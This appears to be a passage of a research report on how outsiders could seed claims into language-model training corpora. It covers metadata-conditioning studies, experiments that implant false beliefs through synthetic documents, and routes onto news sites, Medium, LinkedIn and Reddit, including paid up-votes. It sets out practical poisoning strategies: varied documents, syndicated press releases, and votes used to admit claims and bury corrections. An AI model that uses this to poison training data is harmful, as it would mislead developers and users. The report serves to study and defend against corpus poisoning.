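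Gao and colleagues put web addresses in front of the training text for the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10%, because people don't put a web address in front of their questions. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the questions had no address, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Leaving addresses out of the last 10% raised the average to 56.7%. The model trained this way reached that score after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion. Both had 1.6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment, though they argue that the results vary little between runs.

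Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving with complete addresses. Their model of 1.5 billion parameters needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. They gave addresses to 90% of the documents and mixed the other 10% in throughout training. The benefit was smaller without worked examples in the prompt. After 100 billion tokens, the model with addresses averaged 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7% when the prompt included five examples, compared with 46.9% and 46.7% when it included none. They saw no gain from the schedule that Gao and colleagues used, possibly because the two studies had different data, models and testing software.

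When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a meaningless random string, the model scored 56.7%, the same as with the real domains. The labels helped by showing which pages belonged together, even though they no longer identified a site as Wikipedia. Short topic labels written by another model worked about as well, at 56.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups of pages are useful and prioritise them, or may simply organise what it learns better, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

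Part of the benefit from complete web addresses is also unrelated to reputation. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) split addresses into parts and tested each one with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Text placed in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| Path after the domain only | 46.9% |
| Complete address | 47.7% |

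The URL path often summarizes the page, so the model can predict some of the text by copying words from the path. Replacing the address with a detailed quality score gave 47.3%, about the same as using the domain.

### What an address would do for a seeded page

If curators labelled documents with domain names, the roach guide would start with "URL: www.forbes.com", just like the magazine's own reporting, because the outside company's guides were in directories of the same site. A model that had learned to draw more from pages with that label might draw more from the guide too. A complete address would show the directory, so the model could learn to tell the guides from the reporting.

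The HaiEnergy articles would benefit less from domain labels. The label includes the subdomain, so an article on finance.azcentral.com would carry a different label from the Arizona Republic's news pages, and the model would have to learn how reliable that subdomain was from the pages on it. On Reddit, one label would cover every subreddit, good and bad, unless curators included the rest of the address.

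The label might also hurt the seeder. If a text always follows an address in training, the model may learn to reproduce the text mainly when the address is there, and people asking about roaches won't type one. The poor score of the model trained only with addresses is some evidence for this. Adding plain text at the end of training restored the average score, but it may not have restored the model's ability to recall one particular guide.

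The metadata conditioning experiments all measured general ability, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to learn a claim when it carries a trusted source's name. Testing that would require training one model on a false claim labeled with a well-regarded domain and another on the same claim labeled with an obscure one, then comparing their outputs about the claim.

### How models respond to named sources

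It is easier to test how a model reacts to a source's name in front of a question. Gao and colleagues tested the model trained with web addresses on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site.

The model's answers therefore depended on the named source, but trust may not be the reason. A trivia site's pages look like quiz questions, which could help with a quiz whether or not the site is respected. The researchers also made up addresses to suit each test, and these raised the average from 56.7% to 57.2%, even though an address such as factquizmaster.com had no site behind it and so no reputation.

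An ordinary model barely reacted to the same made-up addresses, moving from 55.7% to 55.8%. It produced less toxic text after Wikipedia's address, though, so it had learned something about how Wikipedia sounds, presumably from addresses written in the text of other pages. But these tests measure how a name affects the model when it answers, so they are more relevant to chatbots that search the web than to seeders, whose readers won't mention forbes.com in their questions.

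### Changing the names inside the documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried something much closer to seeding. They tested how firmly a model could come to hold a false belief, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that presented the claim as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture.

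Models usually adopted the false facts and used them in tasks such as writing the software for an oven. They often stuck to these facts when another model disputed them, but they held facts that contradicted basic science less firmly.

To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers had a language model make small revisions to the whole set of documents. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known real ones, another used believable invented names, and a third removed all names and affiliations. None of these changes affected how far the trained model accepted the false fact. A fourth version replaced the technical language with everyday words, and belief fell on some tests, mostly on one that presented the model with highly technical text. That revision also made many documents more generic, so it is hard to say what caused the drop.

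Other changes had a much larger effect. The model believed the false fact more when the documents agreed with each other and stated it plainly, but it hardly mattered whether they looked realistic. A greater variety of documents didn't increase belief when the model was asked directly, but it made the model much more likely to apply the fact in other settings. So a seeder would probably have more influence by writing many different texts that make the same claim than by getting one text onto a famous site.

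### Why the results differ

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found would carry over, and in their setting it mostly didn't. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, since the earlier effect grew with size and Llama 3.3 is 25 times as large as the Pythia model. The set-ups differ in more important ways.

| Study | Sign of the source | Evidence in the training data about which source to rely on | Effect of the source |
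|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Random tag before each definition | Thousands of questions that agreed with one tag and contradicted the other | Small but consistent |
| Berglund and colleagues | Outlet's name before each description | Unsourced descriptions that mostly agreed with one outlet | Large, for recall |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Marker before useful text | Marked facts recurred and the others didn't | Loss of capacity cut from 20 times to twice |
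| Slocum and colleagues | People and institutions named in the text | None | None found |

In the first three studies, the model could learn from its training data that the sign was useful. It couldn't learn this from the documents about cake, so it could rely only on what it already associated with, say, a famous cookery school, and that may not be much. Anyone can put a famous institution's name on a false claim, and many people on the web do, so a name in prose is a poor guide to truth compared with a tag that only one source can use.

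The quantity of text may also have hidden an effect of the source's name. Models usually learned the false facts from somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The 40,000 used here made up half of the fine-tuning text, which may have been enough to teach the claim whatever its apparent source. A seeder could never supply that share of a commercial corpus, and a famous name might matter more when a claim appears only a few times. The researchers also put the same short marker in front of every synthetic document. If a model distinguishes sources partly by how a text begins, all four versions may have looked like the same source.

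I expect the cake experiment to be the better guide to how models learn from a page in an ordinary corpus, unless curators add web addresses, in which case I expect the tag experiments to be.

### What is left of the host in ordinary training text

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi point out that developers normally discard a document's web address, author and date before training, so a model can recognise the host only from the text itself. Sometimes the text reveals the host through a byline, a line such as "our editors may earn a commission", or the magazine's name in the opening paragraph.

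Style can also show where a text comes from. In the follow-up study, Fan and colleagues gave their models 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 writers. They trained a small classifier to identify the writer from the model's internal state, using at most about the first 100 tokens of each article. In the models' later layers, the classifier was right every time on articles it hadn't seen. Some of this may come from subject matter, since journalists tend to cover the same topics, but the models' internal states clearly contain a good deal of information about who wrote a text.

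Writing style doesn't help a seeder benefit from a host site's reputation, because the style comes from the writer. For example, a sales guide on a newspaper's site still reads like a sales guide.

The host's name is more likely to stay in the text when other people cite the page. If a blogger writes "according to Forbes", the name is part of the running text, and no extraction program will remove it. The HaiEnergy campaign created such a citation itself when one of its fake news sites cited the Arizona Republic subdomain. These citations may well persuade human readers. The closest evidence for models is the cake experiment, in which famous names in the text made no difference, though it didn't test newspapers separately.

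## How outsiders get published on news sites, Medium and LinkedIn

An outsider can control a whole page on a news site only if someone at the site agrees, though some publishers agreed years ago to publish whatever a business partner sends. Medium, a blogging platform, and LinkedIn, a professional network, publish what members post and then decide how many people to show it to.

A host's reputation applies to a page only to the extent that the host's editors controlled it, and editorial control varies a lot between the routes outsiders use.

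### Directories run by a partner

Forbes Marketplace, the company behind the roach guide, published in directories of the main Forbes site such as forbes.com/advisor, forbes.com/health and forbes.com/home-improvement. According to a securities filing that Lofgren reproduces, the company had revenue of $22 million and operating earnings of $6.7 million in the first nine months of 2021. Lofgren estimates its 2024 revenue at $236 million a year, but he assumes that revenue grew at the same rate as search traffic, which is also an estimate.

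Marketplace had its own content team, which Forbes presented to readers as the staff of "Forbes Advisor". In *Big Business* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review report on Forbes, the company's chief communications officer, Bill Hankes, described Forbes Advisor as a service in which dedicated journalists review financial products, and said that it was the same thing as Forbes Marketplace. It is unclear from this whether anyone in the Forbes newsroom read the reviews before they appeared. When the reporter showed him a Marketplace post by a "subscriber" in a "paid program", Hankes called it an example of bad labelling.

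The arrangements at CNN and USA Today are harder to see from outside. In *CNN and USA Today Have Fake Websites*, Lofgren looked at CNN Underscored Money, the personal finance part of CNN's shopping section. Every staff biography he checked gave a contractor's email address. The pages ran on a separate installation of the publishing software WordPress, with a navigation bar that closely imitated the one on the rest of Underscored. Their privacy policy named Solutions Underscored LLC. That company's Georgia registration listed its manager as Thomas Callahan, which is also the name of Marketplace's chief financial officer.

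Lofgren found that an editor at USA Today Blueprint had an email address at marketplace.co, Marketplace's own domain. Someone soon took the address off the page but left it in the link behind the email icon.

This is good evidence that a separate company ran both sections, but much weaker evidence about oversight. Lofgren believes that CNN's staff did little or no checking, mainly because he can't see why else CNN would let another company build a separate site on its domain, and he asks readers to correct him if he is wrong. CNN did tell readers that Underscored's editors "work independently from the CNN newsroom", in a disclaimer quoted in Tobitt (2024), *Google search change hits publisher Black Friday e-commerce revenue*. But the disclaimer describes the editors as Underscored's own team, so readers wouldn't learn from it that another company might be involved.

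A crawler records the address of each page it fetches. Here the address helps identify the partner's pages, because they all sat under one path. But other publishers use the same layout for their own work. The Wall Street Journal's Buy Side and The Sun's shopping pages have their own directories, and Tobitt explains that separate teams usually run such sections. A directory called "shopping" may therefore hold pages by an outside firm or by the publisher's own employees.

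Some of that work is good, and the money from it helps pay for reporting that earns little by itself. Barry Adams, a search consultant who works with news publishers, told Tobitt he had seen Google penalise rented sections and, along with them, in-house reviews by directly employed writers, who had often used the products themselves. He thought the rented sections held cheaply produced text that search results are better off without. Deborah Carver, a content strategist, defended the wider practice, arguing that it makes sense for publishers to run material that earns money easily next to news that doesn't. A curator who treated every commission link as a sign of an outsider would also throw out honest product tests.

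### Reviews from an outside supplier

A publisher can also buy finished articles and run them among its own, instead of renting out a directory. Sports Illustrated did this with product reviews from a firm called AdVon Commerce, until the news site Futurism reported in November 2023 that some of the reviewers didn't exist.

One of them was "Drew Ortiz". His profile, quoted in an Associated Press story carried by PBS, claimed that he had spent much of his life outdoors and wanted to guide readers to products that would keep them safe there. Futurism found his portrait for sale on a website that offers AI-generated faces. After Futurism questioned the magazine, the authors with such portraits disappeared from its site.

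The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, denied that the articles themselves were AI-generated. In a statement printed by Poynter, it said they were licensed content from AdVon. According to the magazine, AdVon had assured it that humans wrote and edited the reviews, but had let its writers use a pen name, which the magazine didn't condone. Fortune (2023) reported that the magazine removed the articles and ended the partnership. But Futurism's unnamed source at the magazine insisted that AI had written some of the text. In a later investigation quoted by downes.ca, a former AdVon writer said that the staff had worked on a system called MEL until it could write on its own, and that AdVon then let the writers go.

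The publisher paid for the article but apparently could not tell from the text who or what had written it, and relied on the supplier's word.

According to AIPressRoom, the reviews carried a notice that a third party had created them and that the magazine's editorial staff "are not involved in the creation of this content". A similar notice had appeared the month before on Reviewed, USA Today's product review site. Staff at Gannett, the newspaper's owner, noticed reviews there under names that didn't seem to belong to real people, and their union accused the company of publishing "shoddy AI". Gannett also named AdVon as the source.

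This route suits a supplier better than a seeder, because the publisher expects product reviews and would probably notice an essay on machine consciousness. A supplier can write what it likes about the products and sell the same service to several publishers at once.

### Contributors and paid columns

Forbes opened its website to outside writers in 2010. By 2023 it had at least 2,000 of these "contributors" and about 200 newsroom journalists, according to CJR. It still had about 2,100 contributors in January 2025, when *Forbes has laid off about 5% of its staff* (Roush, 2025) relayed a report of the job cuts. Hundreds of contributors publish every day. Their articles run under the Forbes banner on the main site, with the word "contributor" beside the author's name.

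Forbes did little vetting at the start and paid some contributors according to how many visitors they drew, a form of payment it has since dropped. It now seems to do most of its checking after publication. Heather Morgan, who described herself as an economist and rapper, wrote more than fifty pieces for the site between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from company blacklists to handling snakes. Forbes dropped her in what it called a routine semiannual review, months before the authorities arrested her for conspiring to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

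Outsiders can also pay a contributor, instead of the magazine, to promote something. CJR reports that in 2013 a public relations firm paid a contributor $600 to publish a flattering story about Jeffrey Epstein. A website called GetOnForbes.com later claimed to help people place articles. Fortune (2014) investigated stock promotion on financial news sites and described a Forbes contributor named Meyer, who had written about the drug company CytRx. His biography on the site listed him as an options trader and didn't mention any work as a paid writer or for an investor relations firm. Forbes removed his articles, saying they hadn't met its editorial guidelines.

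In all of these cases the label was accurate, since the author really was a contributor, but it left out who was paying. Readers could trust every contributor a little less, but that would be unfair to those who know their subject and write in good faith. Forbes does try to keep the quality up. When it dropped dozens of contributors, its editors told them that it expected at least two articles a month that "make an impact", according to Press Gazette. But that standard is about output and reach, and someone selling a product can meet it as easily as anyone else.

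Forbes also sells space openly. A company can have a writer from outside the newsroom produce an article through BrandVoice, the magazine's marketing platform, or submit its own, which carries a small "brand contributor" tag. Forbes Councils, an invitation-only organisation for executives, advertises "visibility on Forbes.com" as a benefit of joining. Sponsored columns are an old and legitimate business, and readers can learn most of what they need to know from a clear label. A seeder with a budget would also have little trouble publishing here, at least if the message looked like ordinary business advice.

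Control by senior staff can also fail. Forbes fired its chief content officer, Randall Lane, in July 2026 after discovering that he had received an undisclosed payment of about $6 million from the founder of SHOOK Research, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. SHOOK has worked with Forbes on its rankings of wealth advisers since 2016. The payment doesn't show that anyone altered a ranking, but it gave the person in charge of editorial operations a large financial tie to the firm's founder. A ranking's credibility depends on editors being independent of the firm that compiles it.

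### Press releases on newspaper subdomains

The HaiEnergy articles, which promoted the Chinese government's positions, reached their 32 newspaper subdomains with even less involvement from the newspapers. Ryan Serabian, one of the investigators, explained how in Dark Reading's *China Propaganda Spreads via US News Sites, Freelancers, Times Square*. The company FinancialContent appears to offer newspapers stock prices and financial news for their sites. It also takes in stories from newswires, including the two obscure ones the campaign used. A newspaper that only wanted stock prices therefore got the campaign's articles as well.

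A newspaper can have another company host pages under the newspaper's domain. The newspaper creates a subdomain and points it at the other company's servers with an alias in the internet's address system. For example, markets.post-gazette.com pointed to a FinancialContent server, whose pages looked as if they belonged to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. Serabian and colleagues list all 32 subdomains. A few belong to large papers such as the Buffalo News, but 28 begin with "business." and most of those belong to small local papers, such as the Punxsutawney Spirit and the Mammoth Times.

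The same weakness had appeared ten years earlier, in March 2013, when Boston.com, the sister site of the Boston Globe, carried a false story that the New York Times columnist Paul Krugman had filed for bankruptcy. Ron Agrella, a former editor at Boston.com, said that FinancialContent had supplied the story and that nobody at either publication had approved it. He said Boston.com had partnered with the company for stock data, with news stories as an extra "on the side".

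Whoever issues a press release normally pays a newswire a single price to distribute it to many sites. A spreadsheet from Haixun, the Chinese public relations firm linked to the campaign, advertised a package for "high quality media outlets" and listed these subdomains among hundreds of other addresses. Serabian and colleagues found no technical evidence connecting Haixun with the newswires or FinancialContent. Anyone could buy these services, and companies use such newswires every day for ordinary announcements, so the firm may have been only a customer.

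The pages' addresses included the subdomain, the articles credited one of the newswires, and a line at the bottom named FinancialContent's data service as the supplier of "Data & News". Someone who knew to look for these clues could have identified all 32, but few readers would. By the time the report came out, three of the newspapers, including the Arizona Republic, had pointed their subdomains elsewhere.

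A press release can also include claims that no newspaper has checked. The campaign appears to have paid for two small staged protests in Washington in 2022 and then distributed articles about them to the newspaper subdomains. Serabian and colleagues found no account of the protests except from sources tied to the campaign or its paid promoters. In a language model's training data, the protests would look like events that several American newspapers had covered, unless deduplication had reduced the copies to one.

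### Freelancers and experts who don't exist

An outsider who convinces an editor that they are a journalist has the best position, because the article then looks like the host's own work. Someone using the name Margaux Blanchard did this at six publications in 2025. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, found seven articles in all, most of which quoted named people who could not be found online.

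The case came to light because Blanchard pitched a story about a town that doesn't exist. She offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi could find nothing about the town and asked how she had heard of it. She replied with a detailed account involving a retired pathologist, public records requests and a former miner, but she didn't send the records when he asked for them.

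Wired published an article about couples who married inside online games, then removed it two weeks later. According to the magazine's explanation, quoted in Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, the writer answered the editor's notes promptly and aroused no suspicion until payment was due, when she couldn't supply the details that Wired's payment system needed and asked for PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two programs meant to detect AI writing, and both rated it as probably written by a human. Wired's staff concluded that it was a fabrication only after looking more closely at the people in it. The magazine admitted that the article hadn't gone through a proper fact-check or a senior edit, both of which a new contributor should normally get.

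So a news site's usual controls might well have stopped the piece, but Wired hadn't applied them. These controls take time and money, which smaller publications lack. Naked Politics, a British site for young people that paid £75 for an article on mental health services, said the piece had passed its usual editorial process and that limited resources make such checks increasingly hard.

Each publication also made the next one easier. Blanchard sent links to earlier articles with her pitches. A commenter who had rejected an early, clumsy pitch wrote that he might have believed her if she already had bylines in well-known publications. Other outlets, including Mashable and Fast Company, followed up the Wired story. These editors reasonably relied on Wired's reputation when judging a writer, as editors always have, but this time it was poor evidence because Wired had skipped its own checks.

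Tobitt suggests that the motive was simply the fees, but anyone with a claim to spread could use the same method, and a correction may come too late to keep the claim out of a training corpus. Business Insider published two of Blanchard's essays in April and took them down in August, within hours of an enquiry from Press Gazette. It replaced them with notes saying only that they hadn't met its standards. Common Crawl publishes new archives roughly monthly, so it had several chances to fetch the essays before they were removed, and deleting a page from a news site doesn't delete archived copies.

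A cheaper method is to get an invented person quoted in a real journalist's article. Companies and their agents answer journalists' requests for comment on platforms such as Qwoted and ResponseSource, and Press Gazette found that some had sent AI-written answers under names that may have been false. Major outlets then quoted these "experts" on subjects they knew nothing about, and the company behind the expert got its name, and sometimes a link, into the article. The outsider supplies only a sentence or two, but professionals wrote and edited the surrounding text, so neither the article's web address nor its byline could distinguish the outsider's words.

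### Medium and LinkedIn

Anyone with a Medium account can publish an article immediately. No editor reads it first unless the author submits it to a "publication", a collection of articles whose owners choose what to accept. Most articles appear on medium.com or on a subdomain with the author's name, but some authors use their own domain.

After a story is published, Medium decides how widely to distribute it. Under the rules it introduced in 2024, it recommends most acceptable stories to readers who don't yet follow the author, and its curators pick a few for wider promotion, which it calls a boost. It shows AI-generated stories mainly to the author's followers and doesn't allow them behind its paywall, where authors earn money from members' reading. Authors have to disclose AI-generated text near the start of a story, but compliance depends a good deal on their honesty.

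LinkedIn members can also publish posts, articles and newsletters without prior approval. LinkedIn forbids spam and fake profiles, removes what it catches, and limits how widely it promotes content it considers low quality. It is friendlier to AI than Medium is, and has offered paying members an AI tool that helps them write posts.

Two companies that sell AI-detection software have estimated how much of the writing on Medium is AI-generated, and Wired reported both estimates in late 2024. Pangram Labs checked 274,466 posts from a six-week period and judged that more than 47% were probably AI-generated. Originality AI checked 473 posts from 2024 and arrived at about 40%. It also checked posts from 2018, before chatbots could have written them, and its software flagged 3.4%. If the software wrongly flags human writing at that rate and misses no AI writing, the 2024 share falls to about 38%,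 so false alarms explain little of the result.

Originality AI examined 8,795 public LinkedIn posts in English, each longer than 100 words and dating from January 2018 to October 2024. It classed 54% of the most recent ones as likely AI-generated. People are most likely to want help with long posts, so the share among all posts could be lower.

Both detection companies profit when people worry about machine-written text. Detectors can also miss such text as well as raise false alarms, as two programs at Wired did when they judged the Blanchard article to be human-written. Tony Stubblebine, Medium's chief executive, objected that detectors can't distinguish a machine-written story from one whose author used AI lightly. He also thought the total amount of AI text didn't matter much, because Medium's filters and curators keep most of the junk away from readers. LinkedIn replied that it doesn't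 track how many posts its members write with AI, that it sees AI as a help with drafting, and that it has defences against low-quality and duplicate posts.

Stubblebine's second objection is a good one for people who read Medium through its recommendations, but much less so for a training corpus. A crawler that follows links and lists of addresses collects stories regardless of whether Medium boosted them or showed them to nobody, so junk can enter the corpus on equal terms with boosted essays. An obscure story does have fewer links pointing to it, which makes a crawler such as Common Crawl's less likely to select it. But that filter is much weaker than Medium's own, and the crawled text doesn't include the results of Medium's curation, which would be useful to someone curating the corpus.

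Medium and LinkedIn both restrict crawlers. In September 2023, Medium announced that it would by default refuse companies that wanted to train on its writers' stories, and it disallowed OpenAI's crawler in its robots.txt file. Ordinary crawlers, like visitors without a membership, can read only the opening of paywalled stories. LinkedIn's robots.txt allows only the crawlers it names, mainly those of search engines. LinkedIn also puts much of its site behind a login, although visitors without an account can usually open an article.

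Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, so these rules keep out only the companies that respect them. Common Crawl obeys them, and it has relatively few pages from either site. A seeder's LinkedIn posts will probably appear in search results and perhaps influence LinkedIn's own models, since LinkedIn trains on members' posts, but they are unlikely to enter an open corpus. A free Medium story has a better chance, and it may also reach a corpus through copies on other sites.

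Human editors already seem to give Medium's name little weight. One magazine editor told Tobitt about a writer who claimed to have written for The Guardian and The Washington Post but could send links only to Medium articles. The editor counted that against the writer.

### Control and what gives the outsider away

The table sets out who pays, who checks the text and what a reader or crawler could notice on each route.

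| Route | Who pays | Who checks the text before it appears | Where it sits | Sign of the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-run section | Sellers and advertisers | The partner's own editors | Its own directory | Address, sometimes a separate privacy policy |
| Supplied reviews | Sales of the products, in all likelihood | The supplier | Among the site's product reviews | A notice on the page |
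| Contributor column | The publisher, sometimes a hidden client | Few people or nobody | Main site | The word "contributor" |
| Sponsored column | The brand | The publisher's marketing staff | Main site | A small tag |
| Syndicated press release | Whoever issues the release | Sometimes nobody | Subdomain on another company's server | Address and newswire credit |
| Invented freelancer | The publisher | A commissioning editor | Ordinary article page | None |
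| Medium or LinkedIn | Usually nobody | Nobody | Shared domain | The author's account |

In *The Stupidity of Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy*, Lofgren argues that readers want a good answer and don't care who employs the author, so he would object to ranking pages by how much the host was involved. He points out that companies routinely pay agencies to write their blogs and hardly look at the result, and that nobody considers this an abuse. He has run such blogs himself. He also thinks in-house teams can do just as badly. His example is the job site Indeed, whose career advice grew from about two million visits a month in 2019 to nearly 20 million in 2024. As far as he knows, Indeed writes it without an outside partner, and he considers its guide to cover letters worse than useless.

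He is right about readers, and right that a host's involvement doesn't guarantee quality. But a curator who uses a site's reputation is predicting a page's quality from the site's other pages, and that prediction depends heavily on whether the same people produced both. If Indeed's own staff publish thousands of poor guides, those guides are part of Indeed's record and should lower any fair measure of its reputation. The roach guide could be just as poor, but its quality and that of the Forbes reporters' work are weak evidence of each other. An agency-written company blog doesn't cause this problem, since the agency usually writes all of it and the site has no better work by other people to raise its reputation.

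By this test, Medium and LinkedIn give the pages they host almost no reputation, because no common editor reviews them. An author on either site can have a good record, as can a carefully run publication on Medium, but that record doesn't apply to the whole domain. Newspapers have much stronger reputations, and some routes let outsiders benefit from them by publishing pages on a newspaper's site that its staff have never read.

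The routes with the least editorial control are often the easiest for a curator to recognise. Syndicated releases sit on a subdomain and a partner's guides sit in a directory, so a curator who learned about the arrangement could deal with hundreds or thousands of pages together. An article by an invented freelancer isn't set apart in this way, because an editor accepted it as the publication's own. That route is also slower. Blanchard placed seven articles in about four months, pitching each editor separately, whereas a single release could appear on 32 newspapers' subdomains without anyone at the newspapers having read it.

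## Reddit votes as a measure of quality, and the trade in them

Reddit posts appear without review by an editor. Members then vote them up or down, and each subreddit's volunteer moderators remove whatever breaks its rules. A post's score, called karma, is roughly its up-votes minus its down-votes, and accounts collect karma too. People who build training corpora have used a post's karma as a cheap substitute for an editor's judgement, because the voters are unpaid strangers. Sellers now offer votes for a cent or two each.

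### The three-karma rule

The best-known use of karma to select training data was for GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained that they wanted web pages chosen by people, but that paying people to filter a crawl of the whole web would have cost too much. Instead, they collected the outside links that Reddit users had posted before December 2017 and kept those whose posts had at least three karma. They treated that score as a rough sign that other users had found the link worth following, even if only because it was funny. After cleaning, their corpus, WebText, held about 8 million documents.

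Reddit users voted on the post, and the page it linked to could be on any site, so the page's standing came mostly from Reddit rather than from its own host. A roach guide on a domain registered last week could get into WebText as easily as one on forbes.com, provided somebody posted the link and a couple of readers upvoted it.

OpenAI didn't release WebText, so others rebuilt it. Gokaslan and Cohen published OpenWebText in 2019, and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, made OpenWebText2 for its corpus the Pile in 2020. EleutherAI added up the scores of all the posts that linked to the same page and required a total of at least three, which left about 17 million documents. OpenAI kept the same rule when it expanded WebText into WebText2, which it used to train GPT-3. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) applied the same threshold to Reddit's own text in *Dolma*, the forerunner of Dolma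 3, dropping comments with fewer than three votes.

The main open pipelines documented in 2025 and 2026 no longer choose web pages by the karma of the Reddit posts that link to them. Olmo 3 and FineWeb-Edu use text classifiers instead. Votes still have an indirect influence, because the training examples for the DataComp-LM classifier included high-scoring r/ExplainLikeImFive posts, and SmolLM2 was trained on the corpus that classifier selected. Commercial developers publish too little to show whether they still use votes.

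One likely reason for the change is that Reddit links lead to too few pages. The 17 million documents in OpenWebText2 would be less than 0.2% of what Olmo 3's curators had left after deduplication. Quality may be another reason. Li and colleagues compared classifiers trained on different sets of good examples, and pages linked from Reddit came last. Because this tested the classifiers trained on those pages, it is only indirect evidence about karma.

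### What one early vote does

Anyone who uses votes to measure quality assumes that each voter judges the post independently. Weninger, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, and his colleagues tested this by adding votes of their own. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) describes a program that ran every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014. Each time, it randomly gave the newest post on Reddit an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It cast some votes at once and others after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, it recorded the post's final score. The sample was 93,019 posts, split almost evenly between the three groups.

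*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) also reports an experiment of the same design on comments. The paper gives the number of comments as 96,486 in its methods section and 128,316 in its introduction. In both experiments the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing each group with the control group, so the changes below come from other people's later votes.

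| Vote added | Change in average final score | Change in the chance of reaching 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up-vote on a post | +11.02% | +24.6% |
| Down-vote on a post | −5.15% | No clear change |
| Up-vote on a comment | No significant change | Very little |
| Down-vote on a comment | −37.4% | −46.6% |

Much of the effect on posts probably comes from Reddit's ranking. Reddit published its ranking code at the time, and for a post with a positive score the default list used this formula:

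ranking value = log₁₀(score) + (time of posting, in seconds) / 45,000

Posts with higher values come first. A post ranks level with one posted 12.5 hours later if it has ten times the score. Because the ranking uses the logarithm of the score, the first few votes matter most. Going from one point to two lifts a post as much as being 3.8 hours newer would, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 has the same effect as being about 20 seconds newer.

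More readers see a post that ranks higher, and some of them vote. Glenski and Weninger point out that most votes on Reddit are up-votes, and that its customs discourage down-voting posts that aren't spam or off topic. So the extra readers usually raise the post's score, which brings in more readers. Glenski and colleagues estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see.

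Readers may also like a post because others seem to like it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since each added vote changed both the post's position and the score that readers saw. Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains most of the effect for posts.

Comments behave differently because Reddit ranks each one only against other replies to the same parent, and by default it showed only the top 200 comments in a thread. One down-vote may have been enough to push a new comment out of view. The researchers think this probably explains the large drop, but they couldn't check because they hadn't recorded each comment's position in its thread.

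An added up-vote raised the average score but left the median unchanged, and half of all posts ended with a score of two or less. The gains came from posts that were already doing well. The 24.6% increase in the chance of reaching a score of 2,000 is relative to a very small chance, and Glenski and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Up-votes had a significant effect in only 22% of the 500 top subreddits when each was analyzed separately. The experiments are more than a decade old, and Reddit has changed its ranking since.

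Even so, the results weaken karma as a measure of quality. If one stranger's random vote changes the final score by a tenth on average, then part of any high score is luck. Down-votes are the greater worry for a curator who applies a three-vote threshold to comments, as Dolma's curators did. Most comments never receive any votes, so those that pass often do so narrowly, and a single hostile vote can keep an honest reply out of the corpus. A seeder could therefore use votes both to get a claim into the corpus and to exclude corrections of it.

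Glenski and colleagues expected that several artificial votes would have a larger effect than one, but they didn't test this. Their votes also came from accounts they ran themselves, so the experiments don't show how well bought votes work.

### What sellers offer

In 2024, buyers of Reddit promotion mainly wanted visibility in Google search. Many people add "reddit" to their searches to find ordinary people's opinions, so Reddit threads rank well and a plug in one can reach many shoppers. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described a service that used bot accounts to mention its clients' products in comments. This was ordinary parasite SEO with Reddit as the host site. Reddit had already banned most of the accounts the service presented as examples.

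Sellers have since turned their pitch to chatbots, which cite Reddit heavily. Search Engine Journal's *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* describes goods including old accounts, paid up-votes and ghostwritten threads, all sold as "answer engine optimization" (AEO), or getting a brand into chatbots' answers. Some evidence supports the pitch. A marketer interviewed for The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day, and researchers at Cornell Tech found that text from ordinary users can sway AI research tools. None of the offers described here promises a place in training data, although the same posts could end up there.

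The cheapest advertised votes cost one cent each, with a minimum deposit of $5. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) calculates that, at one seller's price of two cents a vote, lifting a planted post into the range that chatbots quote costs about 40 cents, or 20 votes. Agencies that arrange for people to talk about a brand charge far more. Mint's *Brands Suddenly Care About Reddit. Redditors Don’t Return the Feeling* reports one that offers 35 to 100 brand mentions a month for fees starting at $2,500, or $25 to $71 a mention at the starting fee. Its larger package starts at $4,500 and includes getting negative posts removed or replaced.

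The one-cent price comes from *5 Best Sites to Buy Reddit Upvotes in 2026*, a press release on the stock-market subdomain of the Observer-Reporter, a Pennsylvania newspaper. The vote trade is therefore advertised by the same route that the HaiEnergy campaign used for political articles. Stock prices from an outside supplier surround the text, and a notice at the top says it is third-party content that doesn't represent the site's views. A crawler that strips the page down to its main text may lose the notice and keep the recommendations.

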